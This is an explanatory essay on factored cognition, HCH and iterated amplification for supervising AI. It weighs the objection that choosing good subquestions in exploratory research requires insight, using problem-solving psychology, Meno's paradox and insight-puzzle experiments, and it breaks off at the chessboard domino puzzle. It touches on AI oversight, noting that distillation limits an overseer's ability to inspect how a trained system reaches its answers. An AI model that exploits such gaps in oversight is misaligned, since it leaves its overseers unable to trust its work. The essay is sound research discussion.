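# Exploratory search, insight and the problem of knowing which subquestion to ask

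## What it means to solve a problem by breaking it up

Decomposition means replacing a question with subquestions whose answers combine to answer it. People decompose when they multiply large numbers on paper, draw up a budget or divide a building project among trades. Several proposals for supervising capable AI systems also depend on decomposition, in the hope that many limited workers, each answering a small question, can together do or check work that none could manage alone. An old objection is that in research, proof discovery and open-ended design, nobody knows the right small questions until much of the exploring is over. Exploratory search is search of this kind, in which the searcher starts without the useful subgoals and sometimes without a good way to represent the problem.

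Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), illustrates decomposition with the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Suppose a question-answering system returns "I don't know" when someone asks it this directly. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system can still make progress. She first asks how to quantify solubility in water, and the system answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then knows to ask how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (two kilograms). She concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

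The system supplied a definition and two facts, while the person chose the subquestions and made the comparison. Her first question mattered most, because the definition it produced determined the form of the next two. Anyone who remembers some school chemistry would think to ask it. It is far less clear whether much harder problems have equally good first questions.

### Factored cognition and HCH

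*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research organisation Ought, scales the idea up with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could look up facts and do calculations, but you could not say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like if you had never studied that part of physics. The experiment then lets you delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If each copy also has 100 copies to delegate to, two levels make 10,100 copies and three levels make more than a million, with nobody thinking for longer than 15 minutes.

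Factored cognition means solving hard problems through many small, mostly self-contained contributions from workers who do not see the whole problem. These are typically short-lived workers, meaning people or running copies of a model that work for a fixed short time and keep no memory afterwards.

There is more than one way to connect such workers. Ought, in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, writes H for a human worker with 15 minutes and f(x, n) for a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to H. The simplest procedure hands over the task and returns whatever comes back:

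f(x, n) = H(x)

A chain of workers can do more. Each receives the task, the number of calls remaining and the partial answer from the worker before, so that for three calls

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where "init" stands for the blank starting point. (Ought's relay experiment explored factored cognition on programming puzzles.) In a tree, finally, each worker may put subquestions to further workers, who may do the same, until the n calls run out.

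Without the limit on calls, the tree becomes HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Christiano's definition, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is an idealisation that nobody could build, but it is useful for asking what decomposition could achieve with unlimited resources. If HCH cannot solve a task, then presumably no smaller tree of the same people can either.

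Given enough workers, such a tree can execute any method that somebody has written down. Ought allows workers to pass pointers, short references that stand for data too large for one person to read, much as a page number stands for a page. Pointers and subquestions together make the arrangement computationally universal. Each worker could, for instance, carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, a minimal abstract computer that can run any program. The tree fails only when people thinking in short stretches cannot come up with the method.

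### Amplification and distillation

A tree of a million people is too slow and expensive to run. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes building the tree one level at a time and training a fast system to stand in for everything below it. Amplification means combining many calls to a weak system so that they act as a stronger one, and distillation means training a new, faster system to imitate the result.

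In their version, a human expert H works with a learning system X. The expert receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁, which X answers with A₁. After k such exchanges, the expert writes a final answer A. Together they form the amplified system, Amplify^H(X), and each session produces a record (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A). A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate the expert's choice of subquestions and final answers, which saves the expert time. H′ and X then answer many questions together, and X trains on the resulting question-answer pairs.

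At first X answers at random, and the expert can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. The expert can then rely on them to answer slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer, and the range of questions X can answer grows. OpenAI, where all three authors worked, describes the same process as people breaking slightly larger tasks into pieces that the systems from the previous stage can already solve.

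Christiano and his co-authors tried the procedure on five toy problems. In one of them X receives a permutation σ of up to 64 elements, that is, a rule that shuffles them, and has to say where an element x ends up after k applications. The decomposition halves the number of applications each time:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

Applying the rule twenty times can be broken up into applying it ten times and then ten times more. On all five problems, X learned almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. The procedure that supplied the decompositions had to run only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

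However, that procedure was a hand-written algorithm, and no person chose any of the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The results are good evidence that a system can learn a decomposition somebody already has, but they don't address how to find one.

Researchers want such a scheme mainly because machine learning needs a training signal, some way of telling better outputs from worse. The rules of Go provide one automatically, and people can provide one by labelling photographs. But no individual can take in enough to judge an economic policy or the security of a large computer network, and the consequences may take years to appear. Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, where data on long-term outcomes would take ten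 years to arrive. An evaluator could ask separately about usefulness, cost and possible risks, then split usefulness into forecast ridership, reliability and the needs of particular groups of passengers. The split need not be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself working together even if they do only 10 per cent better than one copy alone.

Ought gives another reason for breaking problems up. When people deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts, others can record those actions, train a model to imitate them and apply the model repeatedly. An overseer, the person or trusted system that has to judge work it could not have produced alone, can also read each small piece. The hope is to build a strong system from parts that somebody has reason to trust. Distillation weakens this basis for trust somewhat, because it uses the tree of subquestions only to generate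 training data. The trained system may reach its answers by an entirely different route, so reading the pieces does not show an overseer how the finished system works.

### Problem spaces and ill-structured problems

Cognitive psychology has terms for the part of this that remains open, which is how to find the method. In *Human Problem Solving*, their summary of the theory as of 1970, Simon and Newell distinguish the task as an all-knowing observer would describe it from the problem space, which is the solver's own representation of the task. A problem space consists of states, moves between them, and a test for whether the goal has been reached. Solving the problem means searching the space for a state that passes the test.

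If every state in a search space offers b moves (the branching factor) and the goal is d moves away (the depth), there are about b^d paths to consider. With ten moves at each state and a goal six moves away, there are a million paths, and one more move makes it ten million. If the solver is given a state halfway along a successful six-move path, it can instead do two searches of three moves each, about 2,000 paths in all. This saving is much of the appeal of decomposition, but it is available only to a solver who has the halfway state before the search begins.

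People rarely solve a problem by checking every possibility. Simon and Newell gave subjects the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The other nine letters can be assigned to the remaining digits in 9! = 362,880 ways. Simon and Newell estimated that testing five assignments a minute would take a month, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They start with the column that has the fewest unknowns. There, D + D is 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column, which narrows the choices there. The Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in formal logic, benefited from similar rules of thumb. For its harder proofs, it typically searched trees of about 50 branches, while the number of possibilities in an exhaustive search would have been hundreds or thousands of digits long.

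The choice of problem space can matter more than the search inside it. Simon and Newell ask how a tennis club should pair 109 players in a knockout tournament to play as few matches as possible. The space of all possible pairings is too large to search. But each match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every arrangement takes 108 matches and no search is needed. Simon and Newell conceded that they had only fragmentary and conjectural answers to how people arrive at a helpful space. But they rejected the claim that the real work ends once the solver has one, because the second puzzle of any type would then be trivial, and their subjects did not find it so.

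Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, took up the cases in which the space itself is in doubt. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for a proposed solution, which a machine could apply.
2. At least one problem space can represent the start, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. The space can also represent every move that the solver might consider, legal or not.
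4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If the task involves acting on the external world, the space reflects the effects of those actions with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. Designing a house lacks nearly all of them, unless the architect uses a standard plan. There is no definite test for a good house, and the architect can always think of new materials or forms partway through the design.

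Simon saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and thought that ill-structured ones needed no new kind of mental process. In his example, an architect divides "house" into floor plan and structure, and structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, recalling further requirements as each component comes up. At any moment the architect is working on something fairly well structured, though the design as a whole is not. The weak point is coordination, since a later decision can undo an earlier one whose reasons the architect has forgotten. A short-lived worker would lack even the architect's memory of the project from week to week, and would have only what somebody else had written down.

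People in an organisation can share such a task. Simon quotes an account from about fifty years earlier of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The naval staff set the general features, specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signals joined in turn, and about fourteen departments worked on the final details. Each department's portion looks well structured. When requirements conflicted, the specialists resolved the conflict at round-table conferences, so they had much more contact with each other than factored cognition allows its workers.

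### Parts known beforehand and parts still to find

Long multiplication is an easy problem to decompose. In Ought's example, a worker who needs to find 351 × 5019 can pass the subquestion 300 × 5019 to somebody else. The other subquestions are 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and the three answers, 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, add up to 1,761,669. The worker can write down all the subquestions without any idea of the result, because splitting a number by its digits works for every pair of numbers.

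Simon doubted that finding a proof is a well-structured problem for every solver, even in formal logic, where precise rules fix the legal steps and a mechanical checker can test any proposed proof. A person may succeed by borrowing from the proof of a different theorem or by reasoning about the logic from outside it, and a list of resources drawn up in advance may not include these. Suppose a proof passes through an intermediate statement, a lemma L. The problem then splits into asking whether L is true and whether the theorem follows from L, and each question may be far easier than the original. But the statement of the theorem seldom specifies L, and a person who has to propose it has no rule like the one for digits.

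Christiano and colleagues maintain that decomposing a task is strictly easier than solving it without help. Critics of decomposition reply that in exploratory work, finding the right subquestions already requires most of the solution. The two sides therefore disagree about whether choosing the parts is as hard as the task itself. Even if choosing them is very hard, it is a separate question whether many workers who each see little of the problem can share the search for the parts, or whether one person has to stay with the problem long enough to see what to ask.

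## The argument that subquestions presuppose a solution

Set out step by step, the critics' objection has four premises.

1. A subquestion is useful only if its answer fits into a solution to the original question.
2. To tell whether the answer will fit, somebody has to know something of the solution's structure.
3. In research, proof discovery and open-ended design, that structure appears only after exploration or after an insight (a change in how a problem is represented that brings a solution within reach).
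4. Workers with little time and little context cannot supply the structure by answering further subquestions.

If all four premises are true, decomposition fails on the problems for which people most want it. Premises 1 and 2 concern what makes a subquestion useful, and one can test them largely by argument and example. Premises 3 and 4 concern how discovery happens and what groups of workers can do, so they need evidence.

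An exercise from linear algebra illustrates the objection's appeal. The task is to prove that no operator T on seven-dimensional real space makes T² + T + I nilpotent. An operator is a rule that sends each vector to another while respecting addition and scaling, and I is the operator that leaves every vector alone. A nilpotent operator is one that sends every vector to zero if you apply it often enough. The proof starts from a theorem: in a real space with an odd number of dimensions, every operator has some nonzero vector v that it merely scales, so that Tv = λv for some number λ. Then

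(T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v = ((λ + ½)² + ¾)v

For every λ, the operator multiplies v by a number that is at least ¾. Applying it repeatedly therefore never gives zero, so the operator is not nilpotent.

Anyone who has this proof can divide it into subquestions. One worker can look up the theorem about odd dimensions, and another, who needs only school mathematics, can check that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. But the exercise mentions neither v nor λ, and seven matters only because it is odd, so someone without the proof could waste a long time asking what is special about seven.

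On the other hand, a student who has taken the course would probably look for a vector like v early on, because that is a standard thing to try with operators. She knows something about the structure of the solution before she has it. Premise 2 requires only "something", and the objection depends heavily on how much that is. If general knowledge of the field counts, premise 2 is plausible but premise 3 looks doubtful, since researchers begin with plenty of general knowledge. If "something" means most of the particular solution, premise 3 is plausible for hard problems, but premise 2 becomes a much stronger claim that needs its own defence.

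### Meno's paradox

The strong reading of premise 2 resembles an argument in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, in which Socrates and Meno try to say what virtue is. When Meno runs out of suggestions and Socrates proposes that they search together, Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing without knowing at all what it is. He also asks what Socrates would put forward as a candidate, and how Socrates would know if he happened to hit on the right one. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: a man cannot search for what he knows, because he has no need to, or for what he does not know, because he does not know what to search for.

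Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that Meno is worried about something more specific than a searcher whose mind is blank, which is the worry an influential reading attributes to him. Meno has plenty of opinions about virtue, but earlier in the dialogue Socrates counts people as not knowing at all what virtue is merely because they cannot define it. Socrates has also ruled out most of what could help. He wants a definition that picks out the single thing because of which all the virtues are virtues. He holds that nobody can know what virtue is like before knowing what it is, or know a part of virtue, such as justice or piety, before knowing the whole. That last rule blocks the obvious decomposition, which is to work out what justice and piety are, one at a time, and build up to virtue.

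Ebrey points out that most searches are easier than this. A person who has lost her keys knows what keys are. Someone looking for a geometric proof knows the result to prove and how geometric proofs work, and would recognise a proof if she found one. A parent with a crying baby cannot be sure what will calm it but has several likely candidates. But if all you know is that you are looking for your nephew's favourite thing to play with, you could be holding it and not realise. Meno's questions are hard to answer only when the searcher has neither promising candidates nor a way to recognise success.

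Plato's solution is that the soul already has the knowledge and learning is a kind of recollection. Few philosophers have accepted this, but a milder version, in which the searcher knows part of the answer in some form, has lasted longer.

### Polanyi's tacit knowledge and Simon's test

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought nobody since Plato had found a better solution to Meno's paradox. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1967), he describes seeing a good problem as sensing that facts are connected in a way nobody yet understands. He argues that if people could state everything they know, Meno would be right and nobody could look for the solution to a problem. Since people do make discoveries by solving problems, he concludes that they must know important things they cannot state. He had already claimed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that no rules account for how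 a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

This would be a problem for factored cognition, because its workers communicate only by written messages. A researcher who cannot explain in words why one question looks more promising than another cannot pass that judgement on to the next worker, which makes premise 4 more plausible. But Polanyi's argument here for the existence of such knowledge is that nothing else resolves the paradox, so another resolution would undercut it.

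Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, rejected the inference that if you know what you are looking for, you have no problem. Simon (1976), in *The Meno Paradox*, agreed, but complained that Bradie had only given an example and had not explained why the inference is generally invalid. Newell and Simon (1976) gave the explanation in its simplest form in a lecture. Stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator, which produces candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. You can have the test without having anything that passes it, so you can know what you are looking for and still have a problem.

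They illustrate this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. The solver knows in advance that the answer will have the form X = E, where E is a number that makes the equation true. She could try numbers at random, but she does better to compare the equation with that form. In 7X + 3 = 2X + 18, the 2X on the right is unwanted, so she subtracts it from both sides to get 5X + 3 = 18. She then subtracts the unwanted 3 to get 5X = 15, and divides by 5 to get X = 3. The general technique, means-ends analysis, is to find a difference between the present state and the goal and choose a step that reduces it. Each difference gives her a subquestion ("how do I get rid of the 2X?"), which she can find from the form of the answer without knowing the answer. Premise 2 is true of this problem, but it doesn't stop her from solving it.

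Few problems are this easy to solve. Newell and Simon acknowledge that knowing how to test a solution does not mean knowing how to construct one. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but players have only rough and often mistaken estimates of which moves lead to it. A solver can do better than generating candidates at random only if the solutions form a pattern, and the solver can detect that pattern and use it to decide which candidates to generate. Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, gives the example of a bridge-building machine in *The Puzzle Principle*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. There might be a thousand ways to attach two boards, a million to connect three and a billion to nail four together. A machine that tried them all would eventually build a workable bridge, but without a way to recognise progress it would take inconceivably long.

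Simon's reply therefore refutes the extreme claim that one cannot search without already having the answer, but it is less help in choosing subquestions. A solver can use a test for the finished solution to decide which subquestion to ask only when, as in the algebra example, the test also shows how far she has got. Newell and Simon also left open how a solver arrives at a suitable problem space. The reply works best for proofs in a formal system, where a mechanical checker provides the test, and worst for open-ended design, where there may be no definite test and the designer is in much the same position as the person looking for the nephew's toy.

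Their argument also assumes scarce resources. Newell and Simon explicitly set aside systems that could search every branch of an exponentially growing tree in parallel. HCH is such a system in theory, because it has an unlimited supply of copies. If workers can test candidate solutions to a problem and its solution has finite length, HCH could try every candidate without any insight. The objection is therefore of practical interest only if it is about trees that someone could actually run or imitate.

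### What makes something a subproblem

Premise 1 depends on the assumption that we can tell a subquestion from thinking in general. A player who studies a chess position for an hour learns many things, each of which could be described as the answer to some question. But "make progress on this position" does not sound like a subproblem in the way that "how good is bishop to e5?" does.

One way to describe the difference is to compare the lengths of the answers, counting only information that matters for the whole problem. After the hour of thought, the player has ideas about many different moves and probably couldn't summarise them briefly. The answer about the bishop may be just "terrible", however much work went into it.

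The same idea explains why good software comes in modules. Suppose a program needs 900,000 lines of code and an amateur writes 50 correct lines an hour. At that rate, 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks, but they won't, because each piece gets harder to write as the number of other pieces it depends on grows. If the program instead divides into three parts of 300,000 lines, connected by short specifications of what each part provides to the others, each team can ignore nearly all of what the other two are doing. Its job is then only a little harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program. On this account, a good decomposition hides as much of each part's complexity from the other parts as possible.

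In factored cognition, a useful answer has to be short as well as relevant, because a worker with 15 minutes and no memory can't use an answer that takes a week to read. But foreseeing which questions have short answers takes some understanding of the problem. The software architect has to guess where the narrow connections will be before anyone has written the code. Similarly, a chess player new to the position doesn't know whether the bishop question can be answered in one word or will require examining ten more lines of play.

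She may not need to know in advance, however. Premise 2 is ambiguous about when somebody has to recognise that an answer fits. A worker could ask ten subquestions, look at the answers and keep the one that helps. She would then need only to recognise a useful answer once she sees it. But the guesses multiply if she cannot judge an answer until the end, and ten candidates at each of six steps again make a million chains. If she can discard bad answers as they arrive, she tries only sixty subquestions. So premise 2 survives only in a weak form, that somebody must be able to judge partial results, before or after asking for them, well enough to keep the search manageable.

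### Logical induction

Subproblems can also help when their answers never become part of the solution. This happened in the discovery of logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance here because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method through a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are prices, so assigning a statement 50 per cent on a given day means being willing to buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run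 efficiently can make unlimited profits from these prices over time while risking only a limited amount.

Many desirable properties follow from this one condition. Suppose the reasoner kept assigning a probability of 80 per cent to statements in an easily recognised class, of which only 60 per cent were true. A trader could sell shares in those statements at 80 cents, pay out 60 cents on average and gain 20 cents a share for ever. The condition forbids unlimited profits, so, roughly speaking, the reasoner cannot go on making that mistake. *Logical Induction*, the longer 2016 paper, lists a series of requirements for good reasoning under logical uncertainty and proves formal versions of ten of them from this condition alone.

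By a fellow researcher's account, Scott Garrabrant started with a list of smaller properties that a solution should have, not with the criterion. He invented systems that achieved these properties one at a time, then found systems that combined more and more of them, and finally one that had them all. The finished construction has no components corresponding to those earlier subproblems. For example, no separate piece keeps its probabilities accurate, because the whole market does that.

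Taken literally, premise 1 is false. A subquestion can help by showing that something is possible, by suggesting a technique or by revealing that an approach is wrong, even if its answer is not part of the final solution. A defender of the objection can narrow it to decomposition proper, in which the answers have to combine. The example does not refute this narrower claim, because Garrabrant's early systems did not combine into the last one.

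This concession weakens the objection somewhat, because workers in a tree can ask exploratory questions as well as questions whose answers will fit together. But the example does not show that short-lived workers could have made the discovery. Garrabrant could use what he had learned from each failed or partial system in his next attempt. Workers without memory would have had to write those lessons down, and a lesson such as "this trick feels close to right" is hard to write down usefully.

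### Does everything have to factor?

A broader case against factored cognition rests more on how many problems people would have to split than on the nature of subquestions. Its sharpest statement came in 2022 from a critic who called it an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered judgement. A commenter objected that such rants state a one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken position. The critic agreed, but thought the benefits of writing this one outweighed the drawbacks. He granted that some problems factor well, as when production lines divide up manufacturing or a competitive market in interchangeable goods divides up a problem of production. But he argued that anyone who relies on factored cognition as the main way to align AI has to factor all the subproblems of alignment, then the subproblems of those, and so on down. If humans cannot factor even one of these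 without missing something crucial, that is enough to spoil the result.

If a project has 100 necessary subproblems and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of factoring well, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent. This calculation is crude because it assumes that the chances are independent and that the list of subproblems is fixed. A subproblem that nobody can split does no harm if one worker can solve it whole in the time available, or if the workers can find another route that avoids it. The critic's argument therefore requires a subproblem that is too big for one worker, that nobody can split, and that lies on every feasible route to the answer.

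His evidence came mainly from working life. He expected a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows contract law to produce a worse contract together than an owner who was also a legal expert. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could or could not write code. He also cited Ought's relay experiment, which he considered a failure. An engineer made a related point about design teams. He said that ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to one another until their understanding overlaps heavily. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and somebody has to know about both to see it. He expected the project to collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

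Commenters replied that organisations are a poor guide to trees of copies. Economists explain many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets by the fact that people want different things, whereas copies of one person would presumably share a goal. The critic answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal. Another commenter described a group house early in the pandemic whose members spent hours each week negotiating what they could do. They replaced the rules with a charge of $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, and the arguments largely stopped. The members had been honest throughout, but they had lacked an easy way to tell each other how much an activity was worth and how much risk it carried, which a shared goal does not provide.

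Copies have two other advantages over employees. Designing a careful way of working together takes the same effort for a million copies of one model as for ten, whereas a firm has to train each employee separately. There can also be far more copies than any firm has employees. If each worker may ask two subquestions, 100 levels of the tree contain about 10³⁰ workers. The critic accepted the first advantage and wanted people to test it, but doubted the second because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Others pointed out that companies keep hiring, which would be odd if extra people contributed nothing. The critic replied that a large group can obviously do more than one person, and that the open question is whether it still can when no member does a large share of the thinking.

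Neither side had measured any of this, and much of the evidence concerns a different difficulty from the one in premises 1 and 2. Lawyers know what the parts of a contract are, but the owner and her lawyer struggle because each has knowledge that is hard to pass to the other. Such cases give some support to premise 4, but they don't show that finding the right subquestions requires a solution. The critic was also more hopeful about factoring mathematics than about factoring anything that involves the real world, although proof discovery is one of the standard examples in the objection.

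### What would support the other two premises

Finished work is weak evidence for premise 3. In a published proof, every lemma seems to have an obvious place, and in a memoir, the decisive idea may seem to have come from nowhere. Records made during the work would be better evidence. Researchers could write down at the start of a project which subquestions they expected to matter, and others could later compare that list with the questions that actually mattered. Premise 3 would gain support if competent people regularly left out the decisive question and found it only after long exploration. It would lose support if the decisive question was usually on the list, or if researchers found it through a routine search of standard techniques.

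To test premise 4, the workers themselves would have to choose the subquestions, on problems that none of them could solve within the time allowed to one worker. They would also need practice, since a group of strangers may fail because of clumsy handovers. The natural comparison is one person who has the same total time and keeps her memory throughout. If the group still failed as experimenters added workers, lengthened their turns and improved their notes, that would be good evidence that the missing structure cannot come from more subquestions. Proving that it cannot would take a mathematical argument about the limits of such groups. A single clear success on a problem of this sort would show that the premise is not true in general.

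## Insight as a change in how a problem is represented

According to premise 3, the structure of a hard problem appears only after exploration or an insight. Psychologists have studied insight for about a century, mostly with small puzzles. Their experiments bear on whether an insight can come from explicit steps that several people could share.

In everyday speech, "insight" combines a feeling of suddenness, a change of representation and a correct result. Only the change of representation matters to the objection. Suppose a solver cannot reach a solution in problem space P in the time she has. She has an insight if she moves to a different space, P′, where she can. The tennis club secretary who stops listing pairings and counts eliminated players has had an insight, whether or not it felt like anything. A sudden conviction can also be wrong, or involve no new way of seeing the problem.

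### The feeling of getting warmer

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, measured the feeling directly. Every 15 seconds, people working on a problem marked a three-centimetre line somewhere between "cold" and "hot" to show how close they thought they were. Some problems were school algebra. Others were puzzles with a reputation for needing insight, such as this one: water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, so when do they cover half of it? (On day 59.)

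If people solve a problem by steadily reducing the difference between their current position and the goal, their warmth ratings should rise steadily too. The ratings did so on the algebra problems, but on the puzzles they stayed fairly flat until the answer came. There were plenty of exceptions to this pattern. Among the 39 people with usable ratings, the rank correlation between type of problem and rise in warmth was 0.35 on one measure and 0.32 on another, where 1 would mean that warmth always rose more on algebra.

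Metcalfe and Wiebe also asked people to rank five unsolved problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them. The rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with later success for algebra, but only 0.08 for the puzzles, which is not reliably different from zero. People expected to solve 59 per cent of the puzzles and solved 34 per cent. The puzzles did have a stable order of difficulty, since the whole group's success rate predicted an individual's results very well (0.77), but the solvers themselves were poorly placed to judge it.

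Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by the flat warmth ratings. This is convenient for experimenters, but flat ratings show only that solvers could not gauge their progress, which can happen even when they don't need to see the problem differently. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003), in *What makes an insight problem?*, describe a coin puzzle that illustrates this. The solver has to turn two offset rows of three coins into a ring by sliding three coins, one at a time. The start, the goal and the legal moves are clear from the outset, so there is nothing to reconceive, but only 2 of the 7,426 legal sequences of moves work. Anecdotally, people still get stuck, and the few who succeed feel something like an "aha".

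Sudden answers are right more often than others, though not reliably. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive feelings of warmth and confidence in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked 51 people to work out how 32 short magic tricks were done. Solutions that people said had come by insight were more accurate and were held with more confidence. But confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy for these solutions than for the rest, and people were more likely to repeat a wrong solution in a later recognition test if it had come by insight. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people's warmth, or sense of how close they were to a solution, usually barely changed before they got an insight problem right, and a gradual rise more often preceded a wrong answer.

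A reported flash of insight is some evidence that the idea is right, but someone still has to check it.

### Constraints and chunks

Stellan Ohlsson's representational change theory explains why people get stuck on problems they are able to solve. Past experience gives the solver an initial representation of the problem, and if that representation doesn't allow a solution, she reaches an impasse and has no idea what to do next. She escapes by changing the representation. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, describe two ways this happens. She may drop an assumption about what counts as a legal move or a solution (constraint relaxation), or see a familiar pattern as separate parts (chunk decomposition). They suggest that both are involuntary responses to repeated failure.

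To test this, they used false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver must make true by moving one stick. Experience of arithmetic makes some changes harder to see than others. Most people soon accept that a number can change, but find it harder to see that a plus sign can change, and harder still to see that the answer need not be a calculation. Similarly, people easily split VII into V, I and I, but rarely think of X as two slanted sticks. Knoblich and colleagues used these differences to predict the order of difficulty, and gave 20 students two sets of problems, with five minutes for each problem.

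| What has to change | Example | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | VI = VII + I becomes VII = VI + I | 40 s | 33 s |
| A number and an operator | I = II + II becomes I = III − II | 155 s | 38 s |
| The form of the equation | III = III + III becomes III = III = III | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| A single symbol | XI = III + III becomes VI = III + III | 140 s | 42 s |

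The times in the first set followed the predicted order, and a further experiment with 38 people and new equations gave nearly the same pattern. One encounter with each type was enough to almost eliminate the differences in the second set, even for students who had run out of time and had to be told the answer.

This is fairly encouraging for short-lived workers, because the students lacked something like "the plus sign can change too", which is short enough to write in a note. But each student carried the lesson over in her own memory, and nobody tested whether a written note would work as well. The experimenters also had to supply the lesson to the students who never found it.

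### Nine dots and four lines

In the best-known puzzle in this literature, you have to connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. In one solution, the first line starts at the bottom-left dot and goes up the left side to a point one step above the square. The second comes down diagonally, through the middle dots of the top row and the right side, to a point one step to the right of the bottom-right dot. The third runs back along the bottom row to the starting dot, and the fourth goes diagonally to the top-right dot. Fewer than 5 per cent of people find any solution.

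In Ohlsson's theory, people see a square and assume that the lines must stay inside it. James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed instead that people stay inside because they seem to be making good progress there. In their account, people judge progress by comparing the number of dots left with the number of lines left. At the start that ratio is 9/4, so a good line should cover at least 2.25 dots, and any side of the square covers three. That leaves six dots and three lines, so the next line should cover at least two new dots. The second and third sides each cover exactly two. People therefore see no sign of trouble until the fourth line, which has to cover two dots but can reach only one.

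The two explanations predict different results when the experimenter draws the first line. If the imagined square is the obstacle, a line that extends beyond it should help, because it shows the solver that lines can leave the square. If false progress is the obstacle, a line inside the square could help more, because the solver would run out of promising moves sooner. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues report in *Modelling insight* that the inside line led to more solutions.

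Ormerod and colleagues also built a program on this principle. It picks the line that covers the most dots, checks it against the ratio, and repeats this until no line is good enough. It then compares the best lines it has drawn. If the dots along them are one unit apart, for instance, it tries extending a line by one unit, which creates a place to turn where there is no dot. The program solved the puzzle in fewer than 5 per cent of its runs, about the human rate, and quickly solved a 13-dot version in which all the turning points were already visible. It changes its own problem space by an explicit procedure, but the researchers had decided in advance how it would represent the dots and which properties of a line it could compare.

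Leaving the square is also only part of the solution. In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich gave 136 people ten minutes each to solve the puzzle. One group saw the ordinary version. The others saw arrows inside the dots that indicated the path, and one of these groups also saw two faint extra dots marking the turning points outside the square. With arrows and extra dots, 28 of 33 people drew a line beyond the square, almost twice as many as in any other group. Arrows alone did not reliably lead people to draw outside the square, but they helped those who did to finish the puzzle. Over 90 per cent of the people who left the square in the groups with hints solved it, compared with half of those without hints.

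Dropping the constraint makes the search space enormous. A line can now end anywhere on the page, so the solver needs some way to narrow the choice again. This explains why earlier experimenters had little success when they simply told people to go outside the square. *Insight and search in katonas five square problem* (2014) reports a similar result for another puzzle. Among the 168 people tested, a hint about searching and a hint about the representation each had little effect alone but a clear effect together.

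The two theories are therefore less opposed than they look. False progress helps explain why people stay too long in a poor space, and the need for a new representation explains why they could not have succeeded there. How much each contributes varies. In two-move matchstick problems, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich found that the change of representation accounted for most of the difficulty and search strategy hardly mattered.

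### Finding the new representation

A solver who has to change her representation needs some way to choose among the alternatives, and a chessboard puzzle suggests one. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from the board.

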